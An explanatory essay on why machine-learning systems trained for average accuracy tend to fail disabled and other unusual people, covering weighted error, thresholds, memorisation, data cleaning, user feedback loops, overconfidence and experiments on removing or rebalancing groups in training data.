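# Why AI systems fail people who differ from their training data, and what large deployments have shown

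## What does it mean to fall outside the norm of a training set?

Most AI systems get their rules from examples. Engineers fit a program to data about some people, then use it on others. The program usually does well on people who look, sound and behave like those in the data, but it tends to make more mistakes about people who don't, often the same people repeatedly. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the cases that researchers and reporters had found by then: voice recognition that failed on higher-pitched voices, diagnostic systems that worked poorly on dark skin, and hiring software that marked down women's résumés.

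### Some terms

A spam filter illustrates most of the vocabulary. Its *training data* are old emails, each with a *label*, the recorded answer of "spam" or "not spam", which may come from a user who clicked a button. The *model* is the rule that a computer fits to these examples. It takes the words of a new email and returns a score for how likely the email is to be spam. To test the model, developers count its mistakes on a *test set* of labelled emails that were not used in the fitting. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act makes the same distinction between data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters" and data for an "independent evaluation". But the evaluation is less independent if developers draw both sets from the same collection of emails, because anyone missing from the training data will also be missing from the test set.

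To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the filter moves an email to the spam folder. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for beginners in machine learning, warns that the obvious choice of 50% can be a bad one, for instance when spam is very rare or when losing a real email does more damage than reading an unwanted one. At any threshold, the filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a real email in the spam folder, and a false negative is spam in the inbox. A higher threshold sends fewer real emails to the spam folder but lets more spam through. In systems that compare faces or fingerprints, the corresponding errors are a *false match*, where the system mistakes two people for the same person, and a *false rejection*, where it fails to recognise someone as themselves.

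The last case is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Suppose an office trains a spam filter on its own mail, and a pharmacy then installs it. At the office, drug names were a near-certain sign of spam, but legitimate mail at a pharmacy is full of them. The filter now discards real orders, even though its rule hasn't changed and its test score at the office was excellent.

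### When an error becomes an action

*Smart technology* refers to devices and services that sense people, run a model on what they sense, and act on the result, such as a lock that opens to a known face, a crossing signal that waits for pedestrians, or a car that drives itself. A wrongly filed email stays in its folder until somebody finds it, but a smart device may act on a mistake before anyone notices. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that such systems are active, not passive, and gives a robotic arm as an example of what they can move.

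When AI controls a lock or a car, its errors have physical effects. The door stays shut if the lock wrongly rejects a tenant, and the car keeps going if its detector misses a pedestrian. A guard could recognize the tenant, but the lock was meant to make a guard unnecessary. In 2018 an autonomous Uber in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle. Whittaker and colleagues quote a press account of the federal investigation, which reported that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and then kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other". They ask whether the bicycle caused the misclassification and whether a wheelchair would do the same, but they don't claim to know.

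### How an average of 97.9% can mislead

Suppose 10,000 people each try once to open a door that unlocks by face recognition. The training data covered people like 9,800 of them well and people like the other 200 badly.

| Users | Number | Accuracy | People shut out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well covered | 9,800 | 98.5% | 147 |
| Badly covered | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 97.9% | 207 |

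Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the users: 0.98 × 98.5% + 0.02 × 70% = 97.9%. The maker can truthfully advertise that figure, but the failure rate is 1.5% for the well-covered users and 30% for the others, twenty times higher. Those 200 people make up 2% of the users but experience 29% of the failures.

Overall accuracy depends very little on how well the system works for these 200 people. If the door shut out all of them, overall accuracy would still be 96.5%. If engineers raised accuracy for the 200 to 98.5%, they would prevent 57 failures, but preventing 57 failures among the other 9,800 people would raise the average by the same amount. These figures also don't show whether the same people are shut out each day. Failures could be random, so that each of the 200 is shut out about three days in ten, or they could depend on the person's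 face, in which case the same 60 people may never get in.

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives a more extreme example, in which a model predicts each day for a century whether an event will happen. The event happens on only 25 days, and the model predicts "no" every time. It is right on 36,499 of 36,524 days, an accuracy of 99.93%, but it has no predictive power.

The Inclusive Design Research Centre, a Canadian group that works on design for disabled people, proposes in its guidance on AI risks that accuracy for the worst-served subgroup be published beside the average. That would work in the example above because somebody already knew who the 200 people were.

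### Scarce groups and outliers

Often somebody does know. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train models on tasks such as telling blond hair from other hair. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives its make-up: 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. Blond men are a scarce group. They have a name, anyone can count them, and a developer who worries about them can go and find more photographs. The same paper writes the population that a model meets in use as a mixture of groups,

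p_test = Σ β_g p_g,

where p_g describes the data of group g, and β_g is that group's share. The trouble is that the developer doesn't know the shares β_g at training time. A model that meets blond men 1% of the time in training may meet them 10% of the time in some town. Researchers call this *subpopulation shift*, and *Change is Hard* (2023) separates two cases that matter here. In *attribute imbalance* some feature is unevenly represented in the training data, so that the people who have it may be scarce. In *attribute generalization* the feature is missing from the training data altogether and turns up only in use.

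For a scarce group, better data can work. After the *Gender Shades* audit found much higher error rates for Black women than for white men in commercial face analysis, IBM rebalanced its training data and cut the disparity by an order of magnitude, according to Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*. (Trewin worked at IBM.)

Men are 42% of the photographs in CelebA and blond people are 15%, but blond men are rare. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so a data set of 10,000 people has fewer than ten people per combination on average, and in practice many combinations have nobody. Talking about groups is no longer useful at that point. A person whose data lie far from the typical case, and who may resemble no sizeable group, is an *outlier*.

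Trewin argues that this is the normal situation in disability, and that it makes disability a different problem for machine learning than race, gender or age. People can have several impairments at once, each varies in severity, and many change over time. Even people who share a diagnosis may differ too much to be treated as a group, and Trewin quotes the saying that if you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism. There may be too few people with a given type and severity of disability for a computer to find a pattern, and those who prepare data often discard such cases as noise. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, add that current methods may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the training and test data include them.

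Disabled people can fall outside the norm of a training set even though they are very numerous. Trewin cites a US Census Bureau estimate that one American in five is disabled, and Whittaker and colleagues give a figure of a billion people worldwide. A data set could match the census estimate, with 20% of its entries from disabled people, and still include nobody like a particular disabled person. Whittaker and colleagues doubt that adding a "disability" category would help much, since it would cover asthma, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and many other conditions, some of which come and go within a day. Race and gender are also less clear-cut than data sets make them look. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) points out that every legally protected category is internally diverse, and disability especially so.

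I would not draw the line between scarce groups and outliers too sharply, and disabled people can fall on either side of it. Deaf speakers are numerous enough that Trewin suggests building separate speech models for them, which treats them as a scarce group. Wheelchair users may be a scarce group in street footage, and a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards is an outlier among them. The design researcher Jutta Treviranus showed driving models footage of a friend who moves this way. Whether someone is an outlier also depends on the task. Someone with an unusual gait is an outlier for a camera that recognises people by their walk, but not for a spam filter.

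An outlier can also disappear before training begins, when developers decide what to record about people. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call this the "individual representation problem". One of their examples is an 89-year-old who is an active gymnast: a system that records age and little else will offer a walking aid. They ask what would happen if each person listed the characteristics relevant to their own case, say for a loan. To compare two lists A and B they use the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items on the two lists together:

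J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two applicants who have five items each and share four of them have a similarity score of 4/6, or about 0.67. An applicant with five items who shares only one with each of the others scores 1/9, or about 0.11, against all of them, which is a fair numerical description of an outlier.

A model needs the same inputs for everyone, so the developer must choose which items to keep. In Elstner and Potthast's scheme, the developer sets a cut-off τ and keeps only the items that at least a fraction τ of people listed. This is reasonable because a handful of cases can't support a reliable estimate of what an item predicts. But if τ is 5% and an applicant has five relevant items, four of which only 1% of people list, the model will use only one of the five to decide the case. So far the scheme has run only on synthetic data, and it assumes that people know what is relevant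 about themselves and report it truthfully. It shows how a model can miss most of what is relevant about a person, but not how often this happens in real systems.

### Treviranus's centre and edge

Treviranus, who founded and directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has been asking almost everyone she meets since 1979 what they need to thrive. She calls the plot of their answers the human starburst. In a podcast interview, This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026), she explained that about 80% of the needs sit close together in roughly 20% of the space. The other 20% of needs are scattered across the rest of the space, and disabled people's needs tend to be among them. Products and services work for people at the centre, work less well for those further out, and generally fail at the edge. In an undated essay for the Inclusive Design Research Centre, she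 adds that the outer points lie further and further apart, so a measure designed for one of them may help "a minority of one".

The picture rests on what Treviranus calls a "fairly informal ad hoc data set" of answers from people she happened to meet, who are not a sample of any population. I'd also be wary of the numbers, because how much of "the space" the centre fills depends on how you turn a need into coordinates and where you draw the outer boundary. Her essay also identifies the pattern with both the bell curve and Pareto's 80/20 rule, which are different distributions. These problems don't undermine the general pattern that people near the centre resemble one another, while people at the edge resemble neither the centre nor each other. Trewin's argument agrees with this, but it is weaker support than it looks because Trewin cites Treviranus.

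In an earlier essay on education policy, *The Value of the Statistically Insignificant* (2014), Treviranus criticises the use of large data sets to decide what to fund. Analysts look for effects with statistical power, which means effects on many similar people. Learners at the margins are few and unlike one another, so a programme that suits some of them will help only a small number and will always lose to one for the majority. A better study can't solve this, because nobody can draw a representative sample of people who have little in common. Treviranus says this is why most research on assistive technology in special education is single-subject, within-subject or anecdotal, with almost no results that generalise.

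Treviranus also writes that outliers "may collectively outnumber the norm". This can be true even with 80% of the starburst at the centre, because the 80% counts needs, and one person has many needs. Suppose there are twenty independent traits, and 95% of people are typical in each. Then only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, are typical in all twenty. Real traits are not independent, and being unusual in one of them often does no harm, so the calculation shows only that Treviranus could be right.

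Three years later, Treviranus applied the argument to machine learning in *Are we Teaching our Machines our Biases, Presumptions and Stereotypes?* (2017), an opinion piece that contains no measurements. She objects to "cleaning" data by removing outliers, which she expects to produce systems that can't recognise impaired speech, diagnose complicated illnesses or grant security access to people with "unexpected biometrics".

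Canada now has a voluntary national standard that includes this idea, written by a committee that Treviranus chaired. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data. The definition adds that statistical reasoning is inaccurate or wrong for people who are not average. Taken literally, that is too strong, since a spam filter works as well for a very tall person as for anyone else. The definition also says that proportional representation in the data cannot fix the problem. This is plausible for an outlier, because a proportional share of a data set may round to zero people. The claim is much less obvious for a scarce group, as IBM's rebalanced face data suggest.

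## Why does a model trained for average accuracy do worst on unusual people?

Developers usually pick the model with the lowest average error over all the training examples, a method called *empirical risk minimisation*. This often produces a model that is accurate overall but poor for some groups, such as a speech recogniser that makes more errors with minority accents. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this "representation disparity". Errors also depend on how few examples a group has, how developers clean the data, where they set the threshold, and who stops using the product. More data helps with only some of these causes.

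### What the average counts

Suppose that group g makes up a share π_g of the examples, and that R_g(f) is the error of model f on that group. The total error is

R(f) = Σ π_g R_g(f),

the same weighted average as in the example of the face-recognition door. Take the 200 badly covered people, who were 2% of that door's users. A change to the model that cuts their error by 20 points lowers the total by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. If the change also raises everyone else's error by half a point, the total goes up by 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 points. That is a net loss, so average-error training keeps the old model. Among 10,000 users, the change would have prevented 40 failures and caused 49.

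The calculation is correct. The old model shuts out fewer people, so anyone who cares only about the number of failures should prefer it. Anyone who minds that the failures fall so heavily on the same 200 people may disagree, but the formula doesn't account for that concentration. In the formula, one point of error for the majority counts 49 times as much as one point for the minority.

In some problems the minority has no influence on the solution. Suppose a builder must fix a face camera at one height, and 90 people need it at 150 cm while 10 wheelchair users need it at 110 cm. If each person's error is the distance from their ideal height, then lowering the camera from 150 cm by a centimetre adds 90 cm to the majority's total error and removes 10 cm from the minority's. The height with the lowest average error is exactly 150 cm, and would be even if 49 people out of 100 used wheelchairs.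 Hashimoto and colleagues analyse an abstract version of this problem.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a proof that moving away from the model with the lowest average error always makes results worse for somebody. If another model were better for one group and no worse for the rest, its average error would be lower, so the first model would not have been the optimum. The proof assumes ideal training on the whole population, but real training uses a sample and stops at some point, so it can miss improvements that would make results worse for nobody.

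The conflict also goes away if the model can apply a different rule to each group. A motorised camera that detects wheelchairs can move to 110 cm for one person and 150 cm for the next, so the groups' shares no longer matter. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) use the term *subgroup separability* for how easily a model can tell from the input which group someone belongs to. They measured it in medical images on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it ranged from 0.64 for a patient's sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. The 2% calculation should therefore apply much more strongly to some tasks than to others.

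A drawback of separate rules is that the model learns each group's rule mostly from that group's examples, including any that are mislabelled. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and retrained the models. Where separability was below 0.9, they found no significant loss of accuracy, because the group benefited from correct labels in the other group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose.

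### Why the model learns minorities late

A computer finds a low-error model by taking many small steps. At each step it calculates which small change to the model's settings would reduce the error fastest, a quantity called the gradient, and makes that change. The gradient splits up in the same way as the error:

∇R = Σ (n_g / n) ∇R_g,

where n_g of the n training examples come from group g. A group with 2% of the examples has 2% of the weight in each step. When the groups pull in different directions, the model moves in the majority's direction. The majority's pull weakens as its errors disappear, and only then does the minority's pull have much effect.

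Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, developed a mathematical theory of this delay and measured it. In one experiment they took a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, cut one category from 5,000 pictures to 50, and counted how many passes through the data a network needed to reach 90% accuracy overall and on the rare category. The smallest network needed 450% more passes for the rare category, so if 10 passes were enough overall, the rare category would take 55. The largest needed 145% more. In US census data where high-income women were 3% of the examples, the delay was 416%.

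A developer who stops training when the overall score looks good may stop long before the model has learned the rare cases. But Bachoc and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the training examples. A network can get 90% of 50 pictures right by memorising them, so extra training passes may help much less with rare cases it has never seen.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes a group's weight in the average from the amount of information about it. Developers can count each error on an underrepresented group fifty times, but the model still has only the same few examples to learn from.

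Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained a language model to mark written answers to five questions from California's science test, using about 1,400 answers per question. Students still learning English gave around 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. Human markers gave these students fewer top marks than other students, and the model made that gap 3.4% to 9.0% wider. When the researchers copied some of the rare top-scoring answers to give them more weight, the gap added by the model shrank on three questions and grew on two.

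### Too few examples, or the wrong measurements

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates errors that more data would reduce from errors that it would not by splitting each group's error into variance, bias and noise. *Variance* is the error that depends on which training sample happened to be drawn, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Bias*, in this statistical sense, is the error that comes from using a type of model too rigid to fit the group. *Noise* is the error that remains even with the best possible rule, because the recorded inputs don't determine the answer.

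They describe a group's error as a curve,

error = α n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of examples from the group. The first term shrinks with more data, and δ stays. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a group with 100 examples has an error of 15% and a group with 10,000 has 6%. More examples would close almost all of that gap. But if the smaller group's δ is 0.15, its error will stay above 15% however many of its members the developers recruit.

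*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) gives bounds on how fast the first term shrinks as a group's number of training examples, n, grows. The bound on the group's error falls roughly as 1/n if one of the available rules is perfect for that group. Otherwise, the bound on its excess error over the best available rule falls as 1/√n. If the 9,800 well-covered people and the 200 others at the face-recognition door were training examples, the smaller group would have 1/49 as many, so its bound would be 49 times higher in the first case and 7 times higher in the second. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may be much closer together.

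Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error in a model that used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned over $50,000. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. That gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, but the researchers estimated from fitted curves that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the recorded variables may explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's. If so, finer job categories might help where adding more women to the data would not.

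An age-based system that doesn't record fitness offers a walking aid to an 89-year-old gymnast. Training it on ten thousand more 89-year-olds would not correct this mistake, but recording fitness could. Error is called "irreducible" when no model could remove it using the given inputs, so adding an input can reduce it.

The largest group does not always get the best results. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the total, but the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. It was highest for patients recorded as "Other", who made up 15%. A group's error depends on both its share of the data and how hard its members' outcomes are to predict.

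### Cases that a model can only memorise

A model may be unable to learn a general rule from very few examples. Suppose a data set has n people, and some type of person makes up 1/n of the population. There is about a 37% chance that the data contain nobody of that type, and about the same chance that they contain exactly one. If there is one example, the model can store the answer and apply it to anyone similar, but otherwise it can only guess from people of other types.

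Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, built a theory on this. A model memorises an example if it gets that example right when it was in the training data and would probably get it wrong otherwise. In symbols, the amount of memorisation is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i).

Feldman showed that memorisation, which textbooks generally treat as a failure to learn, can be necessary when the data have a "long tail" of rare types. Each rare type has little effect on average accuracy, but together they have a large effect. In one calculation with 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type, and a model that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

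Some of these single examples come from types so rare that memorising them gains almost nothing. But one example can't show how common its type is, so a model that ignores apparent oddities will also ignore some people whose type will turn up again.

Any limit on memorisation is therefore likely to reduce accuracy most for unusual people. Engineers commonly impose such limits when they compress models or use privacy methods that stop a model from depending too much on any one person's record. In a calculation by Feldman, where two subgroups supplied five-sixths and one-sixth of the data, the same limit on memorisation lowered accuracy by 1.5 points in the larger subgroup and 3.5 points in the smaller.

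Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the pictures, and compared models trained with a given picture to models trained without it. For 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set, they found at least one memorised training picture that raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, there was only one such training picture. This is good evidence that single examples matter for rare cases, but the pictures were of objects and animals, so it isn't direct evidence about groups of people.

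Later work has mostly extended the idea. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features can also help a model with new combinations of them. That would matter for people with several unusual traits, whose exact combination may not appear in the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns, however, that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and that some of the theoretical results may not carry over to typical data sets.

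### Cleaning out the unusual

People usually clean data to remove wrong labels, and one way to find them is to look for examples the model has trouble fitting. A cat labelled "dog" is hard to fit, but so is a correctly labelled picture of an odd-looking dog. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled and unusual examples as statistically indistinguishable during training. When Feldman and Zhang looked at the pictures their models had memorised most, they found a mixture of unusual examples and mistakes.

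They also found that removing the most memorised 32% of ImageNet's training pictures lowered accuracy by about 3.4%, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6%. The memorised pictures therefore contributed more to accuracy than ordinary ones, even with the mistakes among them. I expect accuracy fell more on rare cases than it did overall, but these two figures are averages and can't confirm it.

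Even a cleaning rule that ignores the labels can remove much of a group's data. Suppose developers delete every voice recording whose pitch is more than three standard deviations from the mean. This removes 0.3% of recordings from typical speakers, but 16% from a small group with the same spread and an average pitch two standard deviations above the mean. This supports Treviranus's complaint about removing outliers, at least where the unusual recordings are genuine.

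Keeping all the data is also risky, because some unusual examples are errors or sabotage. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their method, which gives more weight to examples with high error, goes against the older statistical practice of rejecting outliers. An attacker could plant bad examples that look just like a minority group. They left open whether one method could both protect unknown minorities and resist bad data.

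### One threshold for displaced scores

A system can also treat groups differently at the last step, when it applies a threshold. Suppose a face matcher scores pairs of different people, and the average score is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False matches in A | False matches in B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
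| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |

Both groups get the same model and the same threshold, but members of group B are 17 times as likely to falsely match a stranger. A stricter threshold reduces false matches for both groups but increases this ratio, because a bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each step away from its center.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on the US standards institute's face recognition tests, attributes group differences in false matches to displaced scores of this kind. It says these differences occur even with good photographs and may result from underrepresentation in the training data. A model trained on few faces from group B may not have learned which features distinguish those faces from one another.

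A threshold of 4 for group B alone would reduce its false matches to 0.13% but increase its false rejections. If two photographs of the same person score 6 on average in both groups, again with a standard deviation of 1, group B's false rejections would rise from 0.13% to 2.3%.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) examines this problem in systems that return a set of possible labels, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the right label 90% of the time. In one test on bird photographs, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all pictures but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land, which were rare in the data. A group that small hardly affects a shared threshold. If it makes up 2.5% of the data and its sets contain the right label 51% of the time, the rate for everything else needs to be only 91% for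 the overall rate to reach 90%.

Giving each group its own threshold raised the worst group's figure by up to 34.5 points without any change to the model. The worst group's figure varied by up to 35.8 points between training methods with a shared threshold, but by no more than 2.4 with separate thresholds. This suggests that developers sometimes blame the model for a problem in the threshold. But a set that contains both possible labels always contains the right one, so part of the improvement may come from the system answering "either". That answer is less misleading than a wrong one, but it doesn't help when the system has to decide something, such as whether to open a door.

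### When badly served users leave

So far the data have stayed fixed. Many companies retrain their models on data from current users, and people who get bad results may stop being users. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled this as a feedback loop. In the simplest version, the fraction of a group that leaves in each round equals its error rate R, and b new members join:

next users = users × (1 − R) + b.

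The group stops growing or shrinking at b/R users. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and the error rates are those of the face-recognition door, 1.5% and 30%. The first group settles at about 66,700 users and the second at about 3,300, or 5% of the total. Retraining then gives the second group's errors less weight, which can raise its error rate and shrink the group further.

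The loop can develop even from a fair start. In one of their simulations, two groups began with the same size and similar accuracy, but chance fluctuations slightly favoured one. After 500 rounds, the other group supplied almost no data, and the model's error on that group was high. They also proved that a perfectly balanced state can be unstable if improving the model for one group hurts the other enough and users are quick to leave.

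There is less evidence that real users behave this way. Hashimoto and colleagues had 1,000 crowd workers copy out tweets in African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then asked whether they would keep using it. They put the answers into a simulation but did not track whether users actually left over time. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) looked for real departures among drivers on an online platform. Minority drivers were more likely than others to stay, and minority newcomers were no more likely than other newcomers to quit. The study concerns discrimination, not model errors, but it shows that people at a disadvantage don't always leave, possibly because they have no better alternative.

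More recent models show that the outcome depends on the details:

- In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a balanced population becomes unbalanced as users who get no recommendations leave. New users tend to resemble those who remain, which adds to the effect.
- *Stay or Stray* (2026) proves that both groups can stay if their average features are different enough for the system to tell them apart. This fits the earlier point about separate rules.
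- *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates several kinds of loop. When the system keeps updating its record of what users like, its errors about the disadvantaged group disappear. When it learns only from items that it chose to recommend, that group stays underrepresented for much longer.

The loop also requires that people can leave. Someone whom a police system wrongly matches can't cancel the service.

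### Confident about the unfamiliar

A model might do less harm to unusual people if its uncertain predictions about them were flagged, but its confidence score is a poor guide to which predictions are uncertain. Most classifiers use a formula called *softmax* to turn raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. If a road camera's only categories are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", softmax divides the 100% among those three, even when the object in front of the camera is none of them.

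With two labels, the formula is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z typically measures how far the input lies on one side of the boundary between them. At z = 2 the confidence is 88%, at z = 4 it is 98%, and at z = 8 it is 99.97%. An input unlike anything in the training data can lie very far from the boundary, and the model will then be almost certain. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a decade of warnings about this, including a 2019 statement by Hein and colleagues that softmax output cannot identify inputs far from the training data.

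A second cause may matter more. A network reduces each input to a short list of internal features before it assigns a label, and very different inputs can end up with similar features. A woman pushing her wheelchair backwards might produce nearly the same features as someone walking the other way. The model would then predict her direction with the same confidence as it would for any pedestrian, and could be wrong. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on finding medical terms in clinical notes, describes both causes and cites 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues, who considered overlapping features more important.

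Researchers are still looking for a fix. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) trains a model partly on artificial, ambiguous images and rewards it for spreading its confidence evenly across the possible labels. It measures success by the model's average confidence in its top answer on unfamiliar images, which should be low. Such tests often use images from an entirely different collection, and an unusual person may be harder to detect because they resemble the training data in most respects.

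Systems that pass doubtful cases to a human can miss confident errors. If a door system alerts a guard only when its confidence falls below 90%, it will not alert one when it wrongly rejects a tenant with 99% confidence.

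## Is missing data the cause, and does adding more of it help?

In experiments, deleting a group from the training data has often not made a model much worse for that group, and adding more of its members has often not made it better. These results suggest that scarcity is not generally the cause of a group's high error rate, although it is the usual explanation and collecting more data is the usual remedy. IBM's success with rebalanced face data does fit that explanation well.

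### Deleting a group

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran the deletion test on seven data sets that are popular in fairness research. They removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data, kept the whole group in the test data, and repeated each run ten times. Their main measure was *equal opportunity*, the difference between two groups' true positive rates:

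gap = P(predicted yes | truly yes, advantaged group) − P(predicted yes | truly yes, disadvantaged group).

"Yes" means the favourable outcome, such as a high income. In the medical data, it means the presence of a disease. If a model correctly identifies 60% of high-earning men and 52% of high-earning women, the gap is 8 percentage points.

The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers kept everyone in the training data but changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's "yes" labels to "no".

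| Prediction (data set) | Disadvantaged group and its share | Nobody removed | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of "yes" labels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income (Adult) | Women, 32% | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| High income (Adult) | Unmarried or divorced people, 52% | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 |
| No reoffending (Compas) | African-American defendants, 40% | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Low violent crime (Crime) | Non-white communities, 42% | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 |
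| Employment (Folktables) | Non-white people, 11% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Good credit (German) | People aged 25 or under, 19% | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Chest disease (NIH) | Women, 46% | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Skin tumour (Fitzpatrick17k) | People with dark skin, 14% | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

Removing 80% of a group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two cases, women's incomes and women's chest X-rays, and narrowed it by 7 points for unmarried people. The income data also show how different keeping a small share of a group is from keeping none. If the data cover the same 32,561 people as in Chen and colleagues' study, about 1,700 women remained in the training data after the 80% cut, which seems to have been enough to prevent a large change in the gap.

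Several gaps were large to begin with. The model was 36 points worse at recognising high earners among unmarried people, even though they made up more than half of the income data, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain that gap.

Equal opportunity counts only missed cases, not false alarms. A model that detects 90% of disease in both men and women has a gap of zero, even if it gives false alarms to 5% of healthy men and 40% of healthy women. In face recognition, the measure would cover false rejections but not false matches. The gap also stays the same if a model gets equally worse for everyone. Ceccon and colleagues calculated other measures too, including one that covers false alarms, and got broadly similar results, so their finding probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

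Random variation is a bigger problem in some rows. In the German credit data, the 7-point gap had a standard deviation of 13 points across the ten runs, so a real effect of several points could easily go unnoticed. Most of the predictions were also based on tables of facts such as age and occupation. None were based on faces or speech, where IBM's results suggest that scarcity can matter more.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that research puts too much emphasis on underrepresentation, but they urge developers not to use this as an excuse for leaving groups out. When good data about a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using the data for testing first and training second.

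### When a group's share matters

Leaving a group out of the training data does no harm if the rule that a model learns from everyone else also works for that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict when this will happen. They took models trained on a random part of a data set and trained them further on eleven new mixtures. The mixtures were the same size, but one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

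The results varied widely. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the new mixture contained only older patients or none. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the mixture contained no pictures from that source.

Neither rarity in the original data nor poor results reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but the model got no better at reading their X-rays when their share increased.

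A better predictor was how far apart the groups were in the model's internal features. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, so red and green digits with the same answer get similar features, and a model trained further on red digits alone still works on green ones. But the answer does depend on which digit is shown, so high and low digits get different features, and accuracy on high digits drops sharply if the further training includes none.

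They measured the distance between two groups by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the groups' features fall in any given region. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. If the distance is at most ε among people with the same correct answer, then for two models trained on different mixtures,

|A₁(g) − A₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|,

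where A₁(g) and A₂(g) are the models' accuracies on group g, and A₁ and A₂ are their overall accuracies. With ε = 0.02 and overall accuracies half a point apart, changing the mixture can't move the group's accuracy by more than 4.5 points. The proof assumes that the internal features stay fixed. It also works in only one direction, since it shows that a group's share hardly matters when the groups are close together, but not that it must matter when they are far apart. For the high and low digits, ε was 0.17, so the formula allows a change of at least 34 points without requiring any.

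The evidence for the other direction comes from experiments. When the researchers trained whole networks, the correlation between the distance between groups and sensitivity to a group's share of the training data ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. They also forced two groups about 13% closer together inside a model. The sensitivity fell, but it was so small at the start that the drop is weak evidence.

The method could still save money. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. So a hospital with a limited budget might do better to collect more X-rays from unusual views.

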